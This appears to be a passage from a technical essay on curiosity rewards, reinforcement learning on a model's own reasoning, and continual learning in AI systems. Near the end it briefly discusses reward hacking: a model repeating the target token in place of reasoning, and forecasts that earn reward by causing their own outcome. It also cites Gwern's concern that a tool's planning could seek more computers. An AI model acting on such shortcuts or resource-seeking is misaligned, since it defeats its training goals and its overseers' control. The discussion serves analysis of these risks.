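This method only filters out noise that the agent can't influence. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that switched the channel at random. The picture then depended on the agent's action, so the method didn't filter it out. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

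Another remedy is to estimate how much of the error comes from noise and give no reward for that part. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports a test in a small grid world with a television the agent could switch on. The television greatly reduced how much an ordinary error-seeking agent explored, but barely affected one that allowed for noise.

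Rewards for prediction error can also run out too soon. In the game Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' agent got through more than 30% of the first level on curiosity alone, then reached a pit that it could cross only with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. It kept falling in, so it never saw anything beyond the pit that could have rewarded it for crossing. When the researchers moved the agent to the third level and continued its training, the distance it covered fell from about 319 to 98 units. It had learned to predict everything before a difficult obstacle, so it earned almost no reward for going there again.

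### Rewarding what is new

An agent can also earn a reward for seeing something unfamiliar, whether or not it could have predicted it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, do this with two networks. They give the first network random weights and never train it, so it turns each picture x into a list of arbitrary numbers, f(x). The second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the pictures that the agent has seen. The reward is the second network's error,

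r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

This error is small for familiar pictures and usually larger for unfamiliar ones. The same picture always produces the same numbers, so the second network never has to predict a random outcome.

The method averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are so rare that many learning systems had barely left the first room. An average human player scored 4,753, and the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward scored 2,497. An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting the next state scored only 400. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's last action at random moments, and this agent ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms because it couldn't predict which one it would be in.

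Most of the runs behind these results used nearly two billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The method also had trouble with plans whose rewards come late. The first level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. To finish, the agent must leave two easy doors closed and save keys for the last two, but it rarely did this. In another game, Private Eye, it scored 8,666, far below the human average of 69,571.

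Some of the gains in this field also come from better general learning algorithms. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that older curiosity rewards scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge than their inventors reported, mostly because the benchmark combined them with a stronger learning agent. Researchers are still refining the random-network reward. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the first network's output vary at random to make the reward more consistent.

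Even a perfect score with this method would be little evidence that an agent can predict well. The second network learns to copy meaningless numbers, and the method doesn't require a model of what happens after an action. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level, but they could have done so without being able to predict what would happen in any of them.

### Rewarding improvement

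The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded prediction error in his first curious systems, in 1990, and switched to rewarding improvement the following year. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explains the change with two boring places. An agent in a permanently dark room can soon predict everything it will see. An agent in front of static can't predict the dots and never will. Neither has anything left to learn, so neither should earn a reward. (The dark room also shows why designers can't simply reward a curious agent for predicting well. If it could choose what to observe, it might stay in the dark.)

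Schmidhuber's reward is the number of bits that the agent saves when it finds a better way to compress its past observations:

r = C_before(h) − C_after(h).

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and C is the number of bits it needs to encode h, measured before and after the improvement. The reward is roughly the fall in total log loss on past observations, so an agent can earn it without observing anything new. Kepler would have earned a large reward for discovering that planets move in ellipses, because this shortened the description of Tycho Brahe's records.

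A small example shows how much the choice of reward matters. Suppose a robot can spend each minute with either a screen or a toy. The screen shows one of eight pictures at random. The robot already correctly gives each picture a probability of 1/8, so its log loss can't fall below 3 bits. The toy plays one of four tunes, depending on how the robot tips it. At first the robot gives each tune a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits, and each minute of play cuts its average loss by a quarter.

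| Minutes already spent on it | Screen: loss (bits) | Screen: improvement | Toy: loss (bits) | Toy: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

If the reward is the loss, the robot gets 3 bits a minute from watching the screen and never more than 2 from playing with the toy. A robot that always picks the larger reward will watch the screen for as long as it runs and learn nothing. If the reward is the improvement in the loss, the robot gets nothing from the screen, so it plays with the toy. After ten minutes it gets very little from the toy too, so it would do better to look for a new toy.

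Measuring improvement is harder than the table suggests, because a robot can measure its loss only on single events. Suppose the screen showed one picture 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the robot's world model already predicted them with those probabilities. Its loss would be 0.32 bits for the common picture and 2.32 bits for the rare one. If the designer rewarded every drop in loss from one event to the next, the robot would get a reward of 2 bits whenever the common picture followed the rare one, without having learned anything. So the designer has to average over many events, or test an old and a new version of the world model on the same events.

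*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that sat on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit, and another robot that imitated its sounds. One part of the system learned to predict the results of the robot's actions, while another tracked how quickly the average error was falling for each kind of action. The robot mostly chose the kind with the fastest improvement, but sometimes tried others. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes this design as two loops, one that learns about the environment and one that monitors the learning. In every run, the robot progressed in stages from disorganised movements to more complex activities, although nobody had programmed the order.

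Oudeyer also describes a humanoid robot that could move a ball only by pushing a joystick with its hand to make a toy crane push the ball. If the robot had earned a reward only when the ball moved, it would have taken far too long to succeed by chance. Instead it set itself goals and practised those it was improving at fastest. It learned to control its hand first, which led it to the joystick, then the crane and finally the ball, all within a few hours.

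A reward for improvement can still fail when progress comes late. Schmidhuber notes that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can produce all of them. A learner that hadn't found such a program would see no improvement and could give up on the digits as if they were random noise. Similarly, a student who sees no progress in the first hundred hours of studying a subject might give up on it too early.

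A network that forgets one thing while learning another might also earn the same reward repeatedly for relearning what it used to know. Schmidhuber's formula guards against this by testing the compressor on the whole history, but such tests require a lot of computation. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

### Rewarding disagreement

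Designers can also train several world models on the same observations, starting each from different random weights, and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. If there are K models, μₖ is the prediction of model k and μ̄ is their average, the reward is

r = (1/K) Σ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖².

For the screen in the example, all the models eventually give each picture a probability of 1/8. Their predictions then match, so the reward disappears even though the pictures are still unpredictable. Their predictions about the toy differ until they have enough data on it, and then that reward disappears too.

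*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, a system that uses this reward. Plan2Explore plans ahead with its world model and looks for actions that will lead to disagreement, whereas the agents described so far earn their reward after they reach a surprising place.

Similar networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, and an agent that explores where its networks disagree then has no reason to check it. Their predictions can also differ on noise until they have seen enough of it, and training several models takes more compute than training one.

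### Does the world model get better?

Several studies measured more than game scores. In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated room with objects it could move. The agent had a world model and a second network that predicted how large the world model's errors would be after each possible action. The agent favoured actions with large predicted errors. It first learned how its own movements changed its view, and then spent more time on the objects. The resulting world model was better at predicting how objects would move, and what it had learned also helped with recognising and locating them.

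This worked with a reward for error, in a room without a noisy television. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) added distractions in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. Their agent looked around a simulated room in which some things moved in simple patterns, some moved at random, and others behaved more like people or animals. They rewarded improvement by comparing the current world model with an older one whose weights trailed behind:

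r = L(old model) − L(current model),

where L is the prediction loss on the same observations. This gives a practical way to measure learning progress. The agent concentrated on behaviour that was complex but learnable, and it ended up with a better world model than agents that used random-network or disagreement rewards. It explored by looking, so the study is evidence that choosing observations can improve a world model, even when the learner doesn't intervene.

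Plan2Explore's test was less direct. The system first explored by controlling simulated bodies without a task, then used its world model to learn tasks that hadn't been specified during exploration. It performed almost as well as a system that had received the task reward throughout. The world model must therefore have contained much of what those tasks required, though success at them doesn't measure how accurate the model was outside those tasks.

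*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the ExoRL datasets, tested whether agents could learn from data that other agents had collected. The researchers let curious agents explore simulated environments without a task. They then calculated what reward each recorded step would have earned on a particular task, and trained new agents on the records alone. Standard reinforcement learning often fails on fixed records because they cover too few situations, but with the explorers' records it did as well as or better than methods designed for fixed data. Although the study measured success at tasks rather than the accuracy of a world model, it shows that a passive learner can benefit from data that a curious agent collected.

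Together, these studies are good evidence that curiosity rewards can produce better training data than random action, but much weaker evidence that a system needs such rewards to predict better than people. All the environments were small simulations, and none of the learners had trained on human text first.

### Exploring without a curiosity reward

More recent work starts from language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explore without rewarding it for novelty, error or improvement. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After each failed attempt, it wrote notes on what had gone wrong and could read them before trying again. Its weights changed during training but not during the tests.

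The researchers gave actions in early attempts some of the credit for later success. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, the first attempt earns

G = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃.

Suppose a win in Minesweeper, where players have to avoid hidden mines, is worth 1. A risky click that loses the first game but reveals enough to win the second still earns 0.6. A click that loses and reveals nothing useful earns less on average, so training favours the informative click.

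On its first attempt at Minesweeper, the model won 44.1% of games, compared with 52.0% for the best model the researchers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Within three attempts, it won 74.4%, compared with 55.1% for the other model. On two kinds of household task that it hadn't trained on, it succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same number of practice games, but the new one took about twice as long to train.

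These measures of success don't show how well the model could predict. Each new attempt also started from the same position, so part of the gain in Minesweeper may have come from remembering where the mines were. But the study does show that a system can learn to seek information because it helps with something else.

Jiang and colleagues mention that Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to teach exploration by training language models on recorded attempts from many environments. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar with recordings of an expert's experiments. Jiang and colleagues object that a model trained on such records can only imitate exploration.

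### Curiosity as a means

Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that to learn a lot about the world, an AI will probably need to do what curious people do, such as notice a surprise and study it until it makes sense. It doesn't follow that the AI needs the drive to be curious that evolution gave people, or that it will value curiosity for its own sake, as people do.

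He compares this with survival. An AI that has to fetch coffee can work out that it will fail if a truck hits it, and so reject plans that involve stepping in front of one, without needing to fear death. In the same way, an AI can investigate something puzzling because the answer will help it reach a goal.

If the rain forecaster wants a good score, the pressure chart is worth about 0.27 bits a day to her, even if she finds it dull, while a screen full of static is worth nothing because it contains no information about rain. So a system that seeks information only as a means to better predictions can avoid the noisy-TV problem, as long as it can estimate what each piece of information is worth.

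A beginner may not be able to make that estimate. One reader of Soares's post objected that a superintelligent system could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but it first has to become superintelligent. A curiosity drive gives a learner feedback long before it can make such plans. The reader therefore expects powerful AIs to have one unless developers work to avoid it. For the same reason, Byrnes argues that curiosity is needed early in training.

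Another reader replied to Soares that even beginners may not need a curiosity drive, because AIs can learn in ways that animals can't. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but developers can copy a trained network into every new robot. A large group of robots could also explore without any of them being curious. Each could act on a different theory of the world until it succeeded or broke down, and all could learn from the results. The robots would still be running experiments, though, so this argument doesn't show that an AI can do without acting.

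Schmidhuber, the inventor of curiosity rewards, accepts that a sufficiently general reinforcement learner would discover useful curiosity by itself. He recommends building it in because discovering it from scratch could take a huge amount of computing time, especially when other rewards are rare. A curiosity reward may therefore be necessary in practice, though not in principle.

### What a pretrained model changes

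The early-training problem arises because an agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. Next-word prediction doesn't have this problem, since the model gets feedback on every token. A curiosity reward also couldn't change what such a model trains on, because the model doesn't select its training text.

The problem could return when developers turn the trained model into an agent, but by then the model can already succeed occasionally. Before any further training, Jiang and colleagues' model won 4.5% of Minesweeper games on its first attempt and solved 6.8% of problems in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. These rates are poor, but they give reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. The agents in the nine-room maze had none, because they never found the goal without curiosity.

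Pretraining didn't make the model good at exploring, however. Its training text presumably included a lot about learning from mistakes, yet with a simple prompt it won only 8.6% of Minesweeper games within three attempts. Asking it to reflect on its failures raised this to 9.8%. It used its early attempts well only after further training. The model was small, and larger ones may explore better without special training.

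So a pretrained model has much less need for a curiosity reward early in training, at least where its existing knowledge produces some successes. If every known approach to a research problem fails, though, the model could still have no successes to learn from. A reward for improved predictions might help in that case, since a failed experiment can teach a system something even when it brings the solution no closer. If the system already knew that better predictions tend to lead to solutions, it could also value them as a means to solving the problem.

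## Choosing what to think about

A system can gain from making choices even when it can't observe anything new. Suppose a forecaster has the full drawings of a footbridge and an hour to predict whether it will carry a certain load. The drawings contain most of the information she needs, but she could try fifty calculations and has time for only a few. Any real system has to choose what to compute, unlike an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff's, which runs every program. If a system learns to choose by trying different lines of thought and repeating those that work, it is doing reinforcement learning on its own thoughts. This version of the claim that an AI must act doesn't require contact with the outside world.

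### What a calculation is worth

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with a benefit and a cost. The *value of a computation* is how much it can be expected to improve the final decision, minus what it costs in time or other resources. For a forecaster, the decision is which probability to report, so the value of a calculation c is

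V(c) = (expected error without c) − (expected error after c) − (cost of c).

Before calculating anything, the forecaster gives the bridge a 50% chance of holding, so her squared error will be 0.25 whether or not it holds. Suppose a stress calculation would move her forecast to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. At 80%, her expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, and it is the same at 20%. The calculation would therefore reduce her squared error by 0.09 on average. It is worth doing if that reduction outweighs the work involved, and to compare the two, somebody has to decide how much reduction in error would justify an hour of work.

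Further calculations often reduce her expected error by less than earlier ones. Suppose her forecast is now 80%, and another check has a three-in-four chance of raising it to 95% and a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 35%. The check would reduce her expected error by about 0.07, from 0.16 to about 0.09. A calculation that can't change her forecast has negative value because it still takes time.

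This rule is hard to apply because estimating the value of a calculation is itself a calculation. The forecaster could use her whole hour choosing what to calculate. Some calculations are also useless alone but valuable together. Suppose the bridge holds only if two beams bend in the same direction, and each independently has an equal chance of bending left or right. Working out the direction of one beam leaves her forecast at 50%, so if she judged each calculation separately, she would do neither. Working out both would reduce her error from 0.25 to zero.

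An experienced engineer avoids both problems by habit. She has learned from hundreds of earlier bridges which calculations to try first, and she judges a series of calculations by how good the final forecast was. Reinforcement learning can give a machine similar habits. The training may take a lot of compute, but using the habits afterwards takes little.

### Training a model to think before it predicts

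A standard language model does a fixed number of computing steps for each token, whether the token completes a common phrase or answers a hard sum. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) cites theoretical results showing that this limits what a transformer, the usual type of network in language models, can compute. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, lets a transformer compute things it otherwise couldn't, because each extra token gives it another round of computing that can use what it has already written.

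Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this before predicting ordinary text:

1. They take a passage and hide what follows. In one of their examples, the passage ends "Electric force grows with charge", and the next word is "size".
2. The model writes eight separate chains of thought, each ending in a guess.
3. A program compares each guess with the real text and gives it a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
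4. Training makes the chains that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely.

They started with a model of 14 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from another model's worked solutions. The text consisted of competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and they skipped tokens that a small model could predict easily. They then measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly in 200 new samples, at three levels of difficulty:

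| How the model predicted | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, without thinking | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| After thinking, before the new training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After thinking, with the new training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The rise from 3.3% to 45.1% exaggerates the benefit, because at first the model could hardly do the task in the form the researchers set. It is fairer to compare the trained model with one that predicts without thinking first, and the trained model's advantage is then three to four percentage points. That gain made it as accurate on average as a related model more than twice its size that didn't think first.

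This training took a lot of computation. Each chain could run to about 8,000 tokens, and the model wrote several chains per prediction, so it might write 65,000 tokens to practise predicting one. In ordinary training, a model predicts every token in a passage in a single pass. The trained model also has to think before each token when people use it, or it loses the benefit.

Another drawback for forecasting is that the reward depends only on whether the guess is right. A model that gives rain a 60% chance and one that gives it 95% would both guess "rain" and get the same reward. A model trained this way learns to pick the most likely outcome, but not to give accurate probabilities.

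Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a study led by NVIDIA, based the reward on log loss instead. The model writes a thought and then gives a probability for the real next token. The reward is

r = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. Suppose the copy gives the real next token a probability of 0.2. If the thought raises this to 0.4, the reward is 1 bit, and if the thought lowers it to 0.1, the reward is −1 bit. On average, the reward equals the reduction in log loss. This is the benefit part of Russell and Wefald's formula, with log loss as the error. The reward doesn't subtract the cost of thinking, but the researchers limited how long each thought could be.

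Longer thoughts helped only up to a point. The average score on mathematics and science questions rose from 11.5% with a limit of 64 tokens to 42.17% with 2,048, but only to 42.21% with 4,096.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared thinking with reading more. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 170 million tokens of text by their method, and it scored 43.4% on exam questions. The same model scored 38.0% after ordinary next-word training on 6 billion tokens, 35 times as much text. Both kinds of training took about the same amount of computing, counting the thoughts that didn't help. But the exam scores don't show how much better the model became at predicting new text.

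Later training also removed much of the advantage in a larger model. In a model with 12 billion parameters, the method raised the average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions went through the usual later stages, which also include reinforcement learning, the scores were 65.3% without the method and 68.1% with it. On science questions, the version without the method was slightly ahead, scoring 66.9% against 64.8% when averaged over four runs. So some of the early gain probably came from skills that the usual training would have taught anyway.

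Other researchers have tried to reduce how much models think by teaching them where to do it. The model in *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) can stop to think while writing a program. On a set of LeetCode problems, it used about 306 thinking tokens per problem, compared with 441 for a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which did all its thinking at the start. Before training, the model never stopped in the middle, so it had to learn when a pause was worthwhile. Adding thought to an existing model can also make it worse at first. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), which studies models that think before predicting the next chunk of text, reports an initial increase in loss.

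### New abilities or old ones made reliable

All these models had already learned from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning may have taught them new ways to reason, or it may have made them use more often the ones they already used occasionally. If it only does the second, choosing what to think about can't take a system far beyond what passive learning has made possible.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

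1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model (one that has not yet had reinforcement learning) solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, has fallen from about 96% to 50%.

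Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

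A model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model had found at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked. On two harder problems, the base model gave high probabilities to the solutions the trained model wrote. But a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved problems that its own base model couldn't solve even in many attempts.

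This is good evidence that the training Yue and colleagues studied mostly made existing abilities more reliable. It is weaker evidence of a general limit, because they tested fairly small models and left open whether much more training would change the result. They suggest that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

For forecasting, making an ability reliable may be nearly as useful as creating it. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model 256 times and keep the one proof that works, but someone who wants to know whether a government will fall before June can't check which of 256 forecasts is right until June. If only three of them rest on good reasoning, she has no obvious way to find those three, and averaging all the forecasts would give them little weight. Training that makes the good reasoning common therefore improves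 the forecast she gets, even if pass@256 stays the same.

There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning may fail to reach new solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it for a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt has an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

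where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average, σ measures how much the rewards vary, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of a group of eight more than 99% of the time.

Cai and colleagues got past this by training models on a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model could barely solve or not quite solve within 256 attempts. They trained it on solutions to about twenty of these, then used reinforcement learning on a larger set. Across five models, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A few good examples can therefore make reinforcement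 learning much more useful, but the study doesn't show that the models could have found the new solutions alone, since the teacher supplied some of them.

Cai and colleagues also mention work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues, in contrast, found that pass@256 fell as training went on, so the result may depend on how developers run the training.

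A different reply is that models can combine old skills in new ways. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to calculate f(g(x)), a combination the researchers had withheld, and the models could apply what they had learned about combining functions to new settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) similarly joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

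Combining skills can greatly extend what a model can do. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each right one time in ten, it will write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to find it by sampling. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will write the whole solution about 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so saying that the base model "already had" one is meaningful only if it could produce it in a realistic number of attempts.

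Qu tries to reconcile the results by measuring, before training, whether the model ever produces complete solutions and whether it can do the separate steps. This gives three main cases.

- The model sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues found.
- The model can do the steps but hardly ever puts them together. Reinforcement learning may teach it to, if it succeeds often enough to get some reward.
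- The model can't do some of the steps. It probably needs other training first, such as worked examples.

In Qu's own experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models could do every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through their pretraining. This improved the models' success both on the first attempt and over many attempts. When the models first learned to imitate worked solutions, which is the usual practice, reinforcement learning mainly increased how often they produced solutions they could already find.

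The amount of passive learning also affects how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss on the human games was a good predictor of how well it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The researchers found the same pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters.

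Reinforcement learning doesn't always need to start with human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. In self-play, one side wins every game that isn't drawn, so even a beginner gets useful feedback. A beginner at research mathematics may fail every time. Starting with human knowledge therefore matters most where success is rare and partial success is hard to recognise.

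A system can also learn passively how to choose its thoughts. The model trained on a stronger model's written solutions learned new ways of reasoning by imitating them, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned from recordings how to experiment. But a person or another system had to discover those ways of reasoning first.

### Whether such a system is an agent

A model that learns by trying different thoughts is doing agentic learning. It is less clear whether this makes it the kind of agent people worry about, one that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world.

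One argument that it doesn't is the earlier reply to Kokotajlo that influence and resources can't change a text that already exists. A thought can lead to reward only by improving the model's forecast.

Using reinforcement learning doesn't change this by itself, because even ordinary next-word prediction can be described as reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats each token as a choice with a reward. Suppose a model picks a token at random according to its own probabilities and gives the correct token a probability of p. If it earns 1/p for picking the correct token and nothing otherwise, the average training update is the same as for log loss:

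p × (1/p) × ∇log p = ∇log p,

where ∇log p is the change to the weights that raises log p fastest. Calling the method reinforcement learning therefore can't be what makes a system dangerous. What it gets rewarded for is more important.

Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a similar point about Google Maps. The program searches through many possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky thinks that a much more capable AI could work the same way, calculating the best action and then explaining it instead of carrying it out.

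The opposite answer is that a system that learns to think well gains much of what an agent needs. If it can break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach, it can use the same skills to plan actions. Gwern also warns that a powerful tool would contain its own planning processes, which might discover dangerous strategies while answering a question. For example, a system looking for a better forecast might work out that more computers would help. That thought does no harm if the system can only write a probability, but it could if the system can also run programs or send messages while it thinks.

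Rewarding thoughts for their results can also produce thoughts that nobody intended. Dong and colleagues report that when an earlier method rewarded thoughts for helping to predict the next token, the model tended to repeat that token in its thoughts instead of reasoning. The failure was harmless, but it shows that a model can learn a shortcut to the reward even when the text is fixed.

A system's forecasts can't change answers that are already known, just as they can't change old text. But if a system publishes forecasts about open questions and developers later reward it for accuracy, it can earn a reward for a forecast that helps to bring about its own outcome. For instance, a warning that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, which could make the bank fail. Training on questions with known answers avoids this incentive, though it doesn't guarantee that the system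 has no goals. Gwern writes that he took the danger more seriously after he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, which it had learned to do just by predicting text.

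## Whether lasting new understanding needs learning from one's own experience

A language model that works out a new idea normally loses it when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the text. Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that current language models can't build lasting new understanding, and that training them to imitate learners won't give them that ability. Others have replied that good notes or regular retraining could be enough. The source of the new lessons also matters, because a system's weights can change through reading as well as through its own experience.

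### A frozen network that imitates a learner

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean learning such as AlphaZero does over a million games against itself, or a person does over twenty years in a new career. Such learners can start from almost nothing and become experts, acquiring new concepts as well as new facts and working out things that nobody has shown them. Byrnes thinks that people who discuss continual learning often confuse it with keeping track of information, a problem that longer inputs or better notes might solve. He says that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert at 35.

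To test whether a network could acquire this ability by imitation, Byrnes imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random weights and adjusting them over a million rounds of training. A transformer trains on the whole process and learns to predict the program's next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and have it play by making whichever move it predicts. Over the next ten million moves, the original program would keep improving. Byrnes expects that the transformer would not improve or ever find strategies far better than those in its training data.

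A frozen network can keep what it learns during a game only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. The original program keeps what it learns in its weights, and each change builds on the ones before. One reader of Byrnes's argument estimated that in one pass a transformer can carry out at most about as many successive updates as it has layers, however long its input. With 100 layers that is about 100 updates, compared with the program's million. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning program rather than imitating it.

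He accepts that an ideal predictor could do what the transformer can't. Solomonoff's method covers every possible program, including the one that learned Breakout. With enough observations, it would converge on that program and predict its later moves by running it and updating its weights. A transformer can only converge on the setting of its own weights that comes closest. So watching is enough in principle, but a practical network is limited in what it can compute.

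Byrnes also allows that a frozen network might imitate a short period of learning, perhaps as much as a person learns in a minute. He thinks language models are good at imitating a person as he is today, and the same person after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate the learning itself well enough to extend it to years spent building a new field. He adds that none of this implies that language models are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence.

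If Byrnes is right, a system's weights must change for it to build up new understanding, but it doesn't necessarily need to act. If developers retrain a model every month on the latest journals, its weights change too, but it learns passively. Learning from its own experience becomes important when nobody else is making the discoveries. Byrnes imagines a data centre full of geniuses, sealed off for 100 years with a virtual world. He thinks they would develop entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, and that a group of language models with frozen weights would not.

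### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment about linear algebra. Developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's input, without changing its weights, and ask it hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

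His reason is that the concepts build on one another. Nobody can follow a chapter on eigenvectors, the directions that a transformation stretches without turning, before learning how a matrix acts on a direction. The model would have to work up from the simplest concepts within its fixed number of layers, and do so again for every token, because its weights would still contain nothing about matrices. A student with the same books would also be lost at first, but her brain would change as she studied, and after some weeks the early chapters would seem easy. Byrnes says her notes wouldn't help much if she could send them back in time to herself as a beginner.

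One reader replied that notes could do more for a model than this. Each sentence the model writes goes back in at the first layer, as in a chain of thought, so the early layers can use a result that took the whole network to reach. If the sentence is clear enough, the model doesn't have to work out the idea again. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this, but reinforcement learning might train them to write explanations that suit their own early layers, and to look for another when one isn't working.

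The disagreement is about how much work a note saves. Suppose an argument about eigenvectors takes 30 steps, each depending on the last, and the model can manage ten steps per pass. If it can write a note that sums up its progress and takes one step to read, it completes ten steps in the first pass and nine in each later one, so it finishes in the fourth pass. If understanding the note takes as many steps as working it out did, the model never gets beyond the tenth step. Byrnes thinks concepts missing from the weights are like the second case. He points out that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes only add more of the same.

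Byrnes said nobody had run this experiment, and his evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Models are also more likely to fail on unusual private software than on common programming tasks. All this fits his view, but people find unusual software harder too. And companies might buy data even if models could learn a field from a textbook in their input, because training on the book once may be cheaper than processing it for every question.

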